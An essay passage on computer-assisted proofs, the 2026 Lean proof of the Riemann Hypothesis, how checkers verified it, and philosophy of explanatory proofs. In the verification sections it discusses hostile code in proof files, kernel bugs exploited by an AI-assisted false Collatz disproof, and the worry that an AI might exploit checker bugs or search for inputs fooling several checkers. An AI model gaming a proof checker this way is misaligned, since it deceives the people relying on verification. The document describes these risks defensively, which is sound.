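Whichever colour 7,825 gets, it completes a triple of that colour. The number 5 fails in the same way in the small problem, because 1 and 4 are both red, 2 and 3 are both blue, and each pair adds up to 5. You can see in a few steps why those four numbers must have those colours, but for 7,825 only the computer search shows it.

For the five-colour Schur problem, by contrast, Heule counted 2,447,113,088 valid colourings of the numbers 1 to 160. No number has the same colour in all of them, except those whose colours he fixed to avoid counting the same pattern twice.

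A different kind of proof does explain why colouring with five colours must fail eventually. If the numbers 1 to 326 are coloured, one colour, say red, has at least 66 numbers. Subtracting the smallest of these from the others gives 65 differences. None of them can be red, since adding a red difference to the smallest red number would give another red number. The differences therefore use only four colours, so at least 17 of them share one. Subtracting the smallest of these from the rest gives 16 numbers that can have neither of the two colours used so far. Repeating the step leaves 5 numbers in two colours, and then 2 numbers in one. The difference between those two cannot have any of the five colours.

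This argument works for any number of colours, and anyone who follows it can adapt it. But its limit of 326 is about twice the true one, and the argument does not carry over to squares, because the difference of two squares is usually not a square. Fortnow and Gasarch (2016) did not doubt that the triples proof was correct, but they also wanted a human-readable proof that the threshold exists, even with a worse bound.

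Paul Erdős conjectured that, for any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s and any limit, you can choose a step d so that the sum of the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on eventually passes the limit in either the positive or negative direction. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a SAT solver to prove that every sequence of 1,161 terms passes a limit of 2. Their proof took up 13 gigabytes. A year later Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, proved the conjecture for every limit by ordinary mathematics. A huge computer proof is therefore poor evidence that no theoretical proof exists. Tao's proof explains why every limit is eventually passed, but the exact figure of 1,161 comes from the computer search.

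Exact thresholds may have no better explanation than that. Heule and Kullmann describe the triples problem as "random-like", with no symmetry except the exchange of the two colours. The point where colouring fails may depend only on how thousands of triples happen to overlap, which would make 7,825 something like a mathematical coincidence. Such numbers are also risky to guess. The five-colour threshold for sums in which a and b must differ was long conjectured to be 196, but Fred Rowley claims in the title of a draft, cited in *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026), that it exceeds 200. But all five known Schur numbers have a longest colouring that reads the same backwards, like red, blue, blue, red. That pattern may have a reason, though Heule thinks people will probably be able to settle whether it always holds only if it fails somewhere.

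Heule and Kullmann defend proofs of this kind whether or not anyone finds an explanation. Their most practical argument comes from engineering, where the same programs check computer hardware. Finding a fault in a circuit is like finding a colouring that works, and proving that the circuit has no fault is like proving that every colouring fails. They say that in matters of safety "knowledge is more important than understanding", provided that people can trust the answer. This is convincing for a circuit, whose users want it to work and seldom need an elegant reason why it does, but less convincing for a mathematician who wanted the reason.

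Heule and Kullmann also argue that ignoring statements with only very long proofs would leave "random holes in our knowledge", and that people can study such proofs. For example, a checker can list which of the original clauses a proof used. In hardware problems, this list often shows that large parts of the design do not affect safety. But they concede that proofs for colouring problems typically use a large share of the clauses, so the list gives limited insight.

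### Short statements with only enormous proofs

A result that Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 bears on whether a statement as short as the triples theorem could have no short proof. It concerns a series of formal systems for arithmetic, each stronger than the one before. The first deals only with natural numbers, the second also with sets of them, and so on. As Buss (2021) states the result in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, each system has infinitely many theorems that the next system can prove within some fixed number of steps, but no fixed number of steps is enough to prove them all in the original system. Gödel never published a proof. Others proved versions of the claim, and Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for standard formulations of arithmetic with length measured in steps.

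A related construction, which measures length in symbols, shows how a short statement can need a long proof. Let T be a consistent system, meaning one that never proves a contradiction, and let N be a huge number that is quick to write, such as 10^(10^10). Let G be the statement "G has no proof in T of fewer than N symbols". If G had such a proof, T could prove that the proof exists by checking each line. T would then prove both G and its opposite, which a consistent system cannot do. So G has no proof that short, which means G is true. T can still prove G by listing every string of fewer than N symbols and confirming that none is a proof of G.

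That last proof is an exhaustive search, like Heule's. The paragraph above contains a short argument that G is true. The argument is short because it assumes T is consistent, which T cannot prove about itself. A statement whose proofs in one system are all enormous can therefore have a short proof in a stronger system.

None of this proves that the Schur or triples theorems lack short proofs. Logicians construct statements like G specifically to lack short proofs, and G is about its own proofs, whereas the triples theorem is about squares. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) cites speed-up results to argue that modern machine proofs, including the triples proof, seem to resist compression. But those results show only that some theorems have no short proof in a given system. Showing that a particular theorem is one of them would require a separate argument.

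*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) discusses results closer to what SAT solvers do. A logical system may contain sequences of true formulas whose shortest proofs grow faster than any fixed power of the formulas' length, and adding a few clever axioms does not eliminate all such sequences. These results concern infinite sequences, so they do not show that any particular formula is hard to prove either.

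Heule, Kullmann and Marek leave open whether the triples theorem has a proof that people can read. They also say it is conceivable that colouring fails for every number of colours and that each case has its own proof, but that these proofs grow so fast that no single proof in the usual foundations of mathematics covers every case. For three colours, Heule and Kullmann report that colourings exist up to 10 million, and they think nobody may ever find out whether colourings stop at some larger number.

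## What a proof checker certifies: the Riemann Hypothesis proof of 2026

The Riemann Hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many numbers, so the proof of November 2026 had to be a general argument, not an exhaustive search. But at 17 million lines, it is no easier to read than a list of millions of cases, so people have to rely on proof checkers to check whether it is valid.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on, which comes to about 1.645 when s = 2. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. Complex numbers have the form x + iy, where i² = −1 and x is the real part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all of these other points have real part 1/2.

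Those points determine how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates 78,628 primes below one million, 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error for primes below x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is one million.

### What Alpöge released

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note on his website. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An earlier attempt with Claude, which Anthropic described in August, had failed to resolve the hypothesis but produced another result. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), work on the proof began in earnest on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November.

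Alpöge's proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and he did not publish a readable paper. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages.

The files prove five main theorems. One is the Riemann Hypothesis, and another is the same claim for all Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Press reports call the L-function result the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but that name sometimes includes wider families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

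### What the kernel checks

Lean treats a statement as a type, or kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof that every multiple of 6 is even is a function. Given numbers n and k with n = 6k, the function returns the number 3k and a calculation showing that n = 2 × 3k. The kernel checks that this output always has the type "n is even". When a later proof applies the function to 42 = 6 × 7, the kernel only has to confirm that the input has the right type to accept the output as a proof that 42 is even.

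Mathematicians usually write commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and other parts of Lean turn these commands into the objects that the kernel checks. For the Riemann proof, the exported objects fill about 62 gigabytes and include 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sutherland began posting the results of his checks on the day of the release.

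### Compilation, replay and hostile code

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November from the people who develop Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, reports that Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors. To compile them, he had Lean build all the objects and pass them to the kernel. Within a day, dozens of other people had also compiled the files and obtained the same export file.

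Compiling is a weak check on untrusted code, because Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation. A hostile program could interfere with the result or delete the user's files. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends stricter checks for both. Anthropic had earlier produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked an outside mathematician to examine it. In Xena's blog post on how to judge such claims, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician describes running the code only in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer.

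Sutherland next replayed the proof, using a separate program to run every declaration in the compiled files through the official kernel again, without the rest of Lean. The kernel rejected none of them.

Lean can also export the objects as plain data, with no executable code. The checks in the joint statement used this export. Malicious source code might have produced a doctored export, but that would not have helped a cheat, because the programs check the file's contents, which, like Cole's factors, are right or wrong no matter who supplies them.

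The remaining danger is that hostile code could tamper with a checker on the same machine. A reader can avoid this by downloading Sutherland's copy of the export and checking it on a computer that has never run the source. The fastest checker needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes under four minutes on a machine that can run 64 threads at once.

### Independent checkers and kernel bugs

A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept an invalid proof. This happened in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1, you always reach 1.) De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the official kernel accepted the disproof because a check was missing.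 A week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug that the current version no longer had. The Lean team produced a fix within an hour of the bug report.

Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. A checker therefore adds less protection if it reuses another's methods. When OpenAI helped the Lean team search for further mistakes in the official kernel, nanoda, by contrast, caught all the ones they found.

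Both nanoda and lean4lean accepted the Riemann proof. Nanoda took 28 minutes. Five of the 175,187 files reached lean4lean's step limit, but passed when Sutherland raised it.

The newest checker, con-leche, offers a different kind of assurance. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, created it shortly before the Riemann proof appeared. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people feared an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the statement it was given. He had not seen any system do this without being told to, but he thought the real remedy was a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

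Con-leche's proof gives every Lean expression a meaning in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Each statement corresponds to a set, and each accepted proof of it corresponds to a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. The proof covers every possible input, including input designed to deceive the checker. It also answers the worry that Lean's logic might itself be flawed, as long as set theory is consistent.

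De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out that a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to occur in Rust's as well.

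The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not at first check the Riemann proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, so they neither accepted nor rejected it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole export on the day of the release. Sutherland's record from that evening lists the official kernel's run on the export as unfinished, but the next day's joint statement lists both that kernel and con-ron among the checkers used.

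This is somewhat circular. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof of consistency under Breitner's supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked that proof. If the kernel had an undiscovered bug, the proof about con-leche could in principle be wrong too. But one bug in the official kernel would not be enough for a false Riemann proof to pass, because it would also have to get past con-leche itself and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately.

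Hardware can also fail, for instance when an electrical fault changes a digit in memory. As with the four-colour programs, the same random error is very unlikely to recur on other machines. Repeating the check would not expose a design flaw shared by all the processors used, but to hide an error, the flaw would have to affect programs with different code in just the right way.

### Hidden assumptions

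A valid proof can still rest on an assumption nobody has proved. Lean lets a writer declare any statement an axiom, including the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which could then be proved in one line. A writer can also type "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof, and Lean treats that part as an axiom.

Sutherland therefore had Lean list every axiom the five theorems depend on. It listed three, all standard in Lean. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians pick an object from any collection known not to be empty. The third lets them treat objects as equal when they agree in a chosen respect, just as 9 o'clock and 21 o'clock are the same position on a clock face. Proofs in Mathlib routinely use these axioms, and an objection to them would apply to much of modern mathematics as well as to Alpöge's proof.

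An assumption can also be part of the theorem's statement, as in "if X holds, then the Riemann Hypothesis holds". The list of axioms would not show this assumption, so someone has to compare the proved statement with the intended one.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Mathlib has its own definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, from the work of Loeffler and Stoll. In words, it reads:

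> For every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A careful reader will check for details that could change the statement's meaning. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the expression −2(n + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, as it should. Lean also requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1, where the real one has none. The condition that s is not 1 ensures that this value doesn't matter. The "1/2" means one half because the real part of s is a real number. If it were a division of natural numbers, Lean would round it down to 0.

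The reader also has to know that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on wherever that sum converges, and that it is differentiable as a complex function everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. Loeffler and Stoll also used their definitions of related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if those definitions had been wrong.

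To confirm that Alpöge had proved this statement and not another with the same name, volunteers wrote a "challenge" file that contained the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, then compared the statement in that file with his theorem and found an exact match. Sutherland had also confirmed that the Mathlib files used in his check were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

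Other theorems are much harder to check in this respect. Xena's post discusses a machine proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that the system proved it, since a wrongly defined group would probably have left a gap in the list and made the theorem false. But an error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the statement easier to prove.

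Sometimes the formal statement is not the paper's main result, and nobody claims that it is. Such a paper can truthfully be called "checked in Lean" even if no machine has checked its main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

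### The status of the result

On the day of the announcement, IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that experts still had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly. The next day's joint statement settled this question. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the formal statement and the proof, and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the two projects, endorsed the certificate.

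The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers an award, so the listing does not imply that it has found a fault. Even if the proof were published immediately, the institute could not consider an award before late 2028.

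### Whether a proof from a stranger obliges belief

Nobody is obliged to believe gigabytes of unreadable proof from an unknown sender before anyone has checked the file. An unreviewed proof from an AI system deserves suspicion, and the false Collatz disproof shows that even acceptance by the official kernel may not be enough.

People often reply that independent checkers reduce the chance of error to almost nothing. If each checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, three checkers will all accept a given bad proof only one time in a billion.

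This calculation is too optimistic because checkers can share faults, as lean4lean's bug showed. It also assumes that bad proofs arrive at random, but a person or an AI system trying to get a proof accepted may search for an input on which several checkers fail. The Collatz disproof exploited two unrelated bugs at once. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug had become public shortly before, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Nobody knows the error rate under such a deliberate search, so multiplying small numbers gives false precision.

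The better reply to the sceptic, which does not depend on an error rate, is that con-leche's proof rules out a whole class of mistakes, whoever sends the file, and nanoda guards against a flaw in con-leche itself. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, but he published the files and commands, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without it. The checks could still be wrong, but only if set theory is inconsistent or several unlikely failures happened together. By comparison, three papers in OpenAI's release that had no Lean code later had to be retracted because of a sign error.

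Once the checks are done, there is little reason to doubt the proof because of who sent it. Most people will not run the checks and will rely on the word of those who did. Whether they then know that the hypothesis is true is a separate question, but they have at least as much reason to believe it as readers usually have to trust a theorem in a journal.

### What the checks do not cover

The kernel checks a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by the same rules as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, and its output is the same in both cases. The hypothesis is important because mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming that it, or the version for Dirichlet L-functions, is true. Those results no longer need the assumption.

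A checker also cannot show whether an argument is new. It would accept a copy of an old proof, and only people who know the earlier work can judge which ideas are original. It does not record who had those ideas either. Alpöge said that he had steered the research towards a promising approach, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The files contain no evidence for or against that division of credit.

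The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* treats these matters, along with correctness, as part of mathematical research. It calls for shared standards of depth and significance, and for specific authors who take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. It also counts understanding among the products of mathematics. Alpöge's proof meets the demand for independent verification unusually well.

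The checkers confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, but they do not explain why the theorem is true. They do not separate the few ideas that force the zeros to have real part 1/2 from the millions of lines of routine work. The Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof but looked to other mathematicians to help explain its new ideas.

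## What makes a proof explanatory

A proof can leave its theorem unexplained even when it is short enough to check on a pocket calculator. The philosopher Marc Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, gives an example based on the calculator's keys. The digits 1 to 9 form a square, with 1, 2 and 3 in the bottom row and 7, 8 and 9 in the top row. Reading the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123,321 or 951,159. Each of the eight lines can be read starting from either end, which makes 16 numbers, all divisible by 37.

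Sixteen divisions prove this, but they give no idea why 37 keeps turning up. A little algebra does. The digits on each line are evenly spaced, so you can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. (For 951,159, a is 9 and d is −4.) The six-digit number is then

100,000a + 10,000(a + d) + 1,000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a

which equals 111,111a + 12,210d, or 1,221(91a + 10d). Since 1,221 = 3 × 11 × 37, the number is divisible by 37 whatever a and d are.

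Someone who follows the algebra can apply it to new cases, whereas the 16 divisions give no information about a seventeenth number. The algebra shows that all 16 numbers are also divisible by 3 and 11, and that 135,531 is divisible by 37 even though 1, 3 and 5 do not lie on a line of the keypad.

### Whether induction explains

The difference is harder to judge with proofs of the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers, n(n + 1)/2. One proof uses mathematical induction, which means showing that a claim holds for 1, and that if it holds for any number k, it also holds for k + 1. For n = 1, the sum and the formula both give 1. If the formula is right for k, then adding the next number gives k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1), which equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. This is the formula for k + 1, so it holds for every n.

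Another proof writes the sum S twice, the second time backwards:

S = 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + n

S = n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1

To find S = 1 + 2 + … + n, we can write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so 2S = n(n + 1). This pairing proof produces the formula, whereas a proof by induction only confirms a formula that someone has already guessed. Pairing also adapts easily to other sums. For the first n odd numbers, each column adds up to 2n, so the sum is n².

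Philosophers disagree about whether induction explains such results. Lange (2009) quotes both sides in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*. Philip Kitcher wrote that a proof by induction explains its theorem. James Robert Brown thought induction explained this formula better than a diagram does, because the step from n to n + 1 best characterises the natural numbers. Mark Steiner and Gila Hanna held that induction usually does not explain. Lange thought both sides relied mostly on intuition, and offered an argument that inductive proofs generally do not explain.

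Suppose the induction proof explains the formula. Then the formula holds for 5 partly because it holds for 1. But a proof could also start at 5, by checking that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and then show that the formula carries over from each number to the next number up and the next number down. Lange says this proof differs from the usual one only in where it starts, so it must explain the formula equally well. In that case, the formula also holds for 1 partly because it holds for 5. Two facts cannot each help explain the other, so Lange concludes that neither proof explains the formula.

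Baker (2010), in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, replies that the two proofs are not equal. The proof that starts at 5 needs a downward step that induction from 1 does not, and an unnecessary part can spoil an explanation. For example, if a magician casts a spell on water and salt then dissolves in it, the spell is not part of why it dissolves. Baker claims only that Lange has not ruled out inductive proofs being explanatory. Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013), in *Explanation by induction?*, go further and argue, with qualifications, that they are. Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, treats Lange's two proofs as one explanation presented twice, which would remove the circularity.

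Lange allows that people who think 1 comes before the other numbers in some deep sense could resist his argument. Their view has some plausibility for sums, because you reach the sum of the first five numbers by starting with 1 and adding the rest. Lange takes a milder view of a similar example in his 2016 paper, where he says an induction proof has some explanatory value, but less than a proof that treats every case alike, because it treats the first case differently. This seems the fairest verdict on the formula too, and it implies that explanation comes in degrees.

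### Steiner, Kitcher and Lange on what explains

Steiner proposed the earliest of the main modern accounts in 1978. As quoted in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), he held that a proof explains if it uses a characterising property of something in the theorem and makes it evident that the result depends on that property. He defined a characterising property as "a property unique to a given entity or structure within a family" of similar ones. If you put a different member of the family into the proof, the original theorem should fail, and you should be able to see how the result changes.

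Steiner's example is a proof that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 were a/b, with a and b whole numbers, then a² would equal 2b². Every square has an even number of 2s among its prime factors, so a² has an even number of 2s and 2b² has an odd number, which is impossible if they are equal. The same argument works for √3 if you count 3s. It fails for √4, which is the whole number 2, because 4b² has an even number of 2s, just as a² does.

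The calculator algebra passes Steiner's test. If you use four evenly spaced digits instead of three, as in 12,344,321, the same method gives a common factor of 1,111, which is 11 × 101. The factor 37 disappears, and the algebra shows why. Pairing also passes, because changing the sequence changes the formula in a way you can follow.

But Lange gives an example of a proof that explains its theorem yet fails the test. Take a trapezium whose two sloping sides are equal. Mark two points on the left side and their mirror images on the right, then join each left point to the mirror image of the other. The two crossing lines are equally long, because folding the figure down the middle puts one on top of the other. If the sloping sides are unequal, the proof no longer works and no new theorem replaces the original.

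Lange also gives an example of a proof that passes the test but doesn't explain its result. The proof uses induction to show that the product of any three consecutive numbers is divisible by 6, and it adapts easily to show that the product of any four is divisible by 24. But it treats 1 × 2 × 3 as a special case and gives no reason that applies to every such product. A better proof uses the fact that any three consecutive numbers include an even number and a multiple of 3. In *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, Hafner and Mancosu present another proof, which they consider explanatory but Steiner's theory cannot account for.

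Kitcher tied explanation to unification. As Lange describes the account, a proof explains if it follows a pattern from the best collection of argument patterns. That collection derives the most facts from the fewest patterns while placing the strictest limits on what fits each pattern. Pairing does well by this standard, since one pattern gives the sum of any evenly spaced sequence. So does the calculator algebra, which replaces 16 calculations with one.

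Lange's counterexample to Kitcher is the coordinate proof of the trapezium theorem. You give each corner a pair of numbers, calculate the two lengths and find that they are equal. The same routine proves many theorems in geometry, so it should belong to Kitcher's collection of patterns, but it doesn't identify the symmetry that makes the lengths equal. SAT solvers raise a similar difficulty, because they use a few rules to settle both colouring problems and circuit faults without explaining either. Kitcher could reply that those rules are too permissive to count as a pattern, but that reply is less convincing for coordinates, which give a fairly specific recipe. Lange adds that a new method can explain an old theorem even if it proves nothing new, whereas a pattern belongs in Kitcher's collection only if it extends what the collection can prove.

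In Lange's own account, we look for an explanation when some feature of a result stands out. A proof explains the result if it derives that feature from a similar feature of the problem. The feature may be symmetry, simplicity or unity, where unity means that many cases share a property. The striking feature of the calculator numbers is that 37 divides them all, and the algebra derives this from another property they share, their evenly spaced digits.

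The account also shows why it helps to write the sum twice. Some textbooks use a single copy of the sum and pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. This method requires separate calculations for even n and for odd n, where the middle number has no partner. Both calculations give n(n + 1)/2, but the agreement looks like luck. Writing the sum twice covers both cases in one calculation and shows that the numbers balance around (n + 1)/2, whether or not the sequence contains that midpoint.

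Lange's example of symmetry comes from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. A machine picks a number p between 0 and 1 at random and makes a coin that lands heads with probability p. If you toss the coin 2,000 times, every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 is equally likely, with probability 1/2,001. Zeitz sketches a proof by repeated integration, but says it doesn't really explain the answer. He then replaces each toss with another random number between 0 and 1 and counts it as heads if it is below p, which still happens with probability p. There are now 2,001 random numbers, including p, and the number of heads is how many of the others are smaller than p. Since p is equally likely to be in any place when the numbers are put in order of size, every number of heads is equally likely.

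Lange's account implies that if nothing about a result stands out, it makes no sense to ask for an explanation beyond a proof. His example is that the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 equals 4. Mejía Ramos and colleagues offer a possible counterexample. They asked mathematicians which of several proofs best explained why the equation x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2 has only the solutions 1 and 4. This fact seems as unremarkable as Lange's integral, yet the mathematicians largely agreed on which proof explained it best. Lange could answer that something does stand out, since an equation with x³ can have three solutions and this one has two. But if such a small detail is enough, his account rules out very few requests for explanation.

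### Mathematical coincidence

Lange holds that some theorems have no explanation, and he calls them mathematical coincidences. As Baker reports the definition, they have no explanation because they have no unified proof, meaning one that does not split the theorem into separate cases.

The number e, which appears throughout calculus, begins 2.718281828, with the digits 1828 twice in a row. Lange quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who puts the chance of such an early repetition in random digits at one in several thousand. Gowers nevertheless says that mathematicians universally regard it as an amusing coincidence. You can prove that 1828 repeats by adding up 1 + 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 and so on, where each denominator is the product of the whole numbers up to some point. But the series has nothing to do with base ten, so the proof doesn't explain the repetition.

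A coincidence in this sense is still a necessary truth, because e could not have had other digits. Calling a theorem a coincidence is a claim about every possible proof, including those nobody has found. A theorem proved by brute force therefore has an explanation if it also has a unified proof, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The calculator pattern appeared in *The Mathematical Gazette* in 1986, with the question of whether it was a coincidence. Eric Nummela published the algebra the following year in an article called "No Coincidence".

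Mathematicians often expect a result to have an explanation before they find one. D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics* describes a 2015 online collaboration on an infinite sum of reciprocals of polynomials. Calculations had suggested that the terms cancel to exactly zero, and the participants looked for a theoretical explanation. David Speyer later published one. Similarly, Paul Seymour, who helped produce the newer proof of the four-colour theorem, still wants to know the "real" reason it is true. By contrast, the exact threshold of 7,825 in the triples problem is a better candidate for a coincidence.

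Baker's example shows how much the answer can depend on mathematics that nobody has discovered yet. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For the 98 such numbers below 200, you can prove it by writing out 98 sums, but they don't explain why it holds. If someone finds a unified proof of the whole conjecture, the 98 cases will have a common explanation, but if no such proof exists, it may be a coincidence that they all hold.

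### Whether "explanatory" only describes what readers want

In 1987, Michael Resnik and David Kushner doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself. As Lange presents their view, calling a proof explanatory for some audience means only that it is the kind of proof the audience wants. People may want it for its strategy, its clarity or the further information it supplies. *On the word because in mathematics and elsewhere* (2023) similarly asks whom an explanation satisfies, since a class, a colleague and the mathematical community may need different ones. This would account for the quarrel over induction, in which each side could be reporting only what it finds satisfying.

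Lange replies that people can want a proof without finding it explanatory. For example, someone may ask to see all 16 divisions, get them, and be more curious than before about why 37 divides all 16 numbers. This refutes the claim that any proof a reader wants will count as an explanation. A sceptic can claim instead that a proof explains when it satisfies a reader who asks "why", but this leaves little to be sceptical about, because the sceptic still has to say what a good answer to that question looks like.

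Lange's own account also gives the reader a role, since which features of a theorem stand out depends on who is looking. He accepts that extraterrestrials who noticed different features ought to count different proofs as explanatory. But once someone has asked why all 16 numbers are divisible by 37, a proof either derives this from something the numbers share or it does not, whatever the reader's tastes.

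Resnik and Kushner also said that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining. But explanatory language is hardly rare in mathematics. A survey of papers posted online between January and August 2009, summarised by Mejía Ramos and colleagues, found it about half as often in mathematics papers as in physics papers or everyday English.

Some philosophers who are not sceptics also define explanation by its effect on a reader. Mejía Ramos and colleagues call such accounts "epistemic" and contrast them with "ontic" accounts such as Steiner's, in which only the proof itself matters. In one epistemic account, Delarivière, Frans and Van Kerkhove propose that a proof explains a theorem to someone if it gives that person particular abilities. Whether it does could depend on the reader's background, skills and interests, so the same proof might explain the theorem to one mathematician and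 not to another.

### What mathematicians agree on

If explanation were only a matter of taste, mathematicians would probably disagree about which proofs explain. Early studies seemed to suggest that they might, though only indirectly. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to rate how well each of 80 adjectives described a proof they had recently read. Proofs rated "explanatory" also tended to score as useful, precise and not intricate. Inglis and Aberdein then asked 112 mathematicians to rate a single proof on 20 adjectives, which did not include "explanatory", and did not find a high level of agreement.

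Mejía Ramos and colleagues tested agreement more directly, using nine proofs about the equation with solutions 1 and 4 from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof*. They recruited 38 mathematicians, 16 from the University of Auckland and 22 from Rutgers University. Each saw 20 random pairs of proofs and chose the better explanation in each pair, giving 760 judgements. The researchers asked them to consider which argument best explains why the claim holds, not how a particular audience might receive it.

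The researchers converted the choices into a score for each proof. In their model, the probability that proof i beats proof j is e^(bᵢ)/(e^(bᵢ) + e^(bⱼ)), where bᵢ and bⱼ are the proofs' scores, so it depends only on the difference between them.

| Proof | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Factorises the equation in a short prose argument | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
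| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Gives the elementary argument in much more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Rewrites the equation using a standard expansion from calculus | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
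| Experimental | Approximates the solutions by computer | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the judges at random into two groups, calculated the scores separately for each group and correlated them. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and one near 0 would mean none. The average correlation was 0.882 for Auckland, 0.910 for Rutgers and 0.947 for both together. The correlation between the two universities' scores was 0.909. Applied mathematicians agreed somewhat less among themselves (0.803) than pure mathematicians did (0.929).

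This agreement is good evidence that mathematicians mean similar things by "explains", at least for simple algebra. It does not show that they are detecting a property of the proofs that doesn't depend on the reader, because the mathematicians have had similar training and probably imagine similar students. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suggest that agreement might be lower for harder or more specialised proofs.

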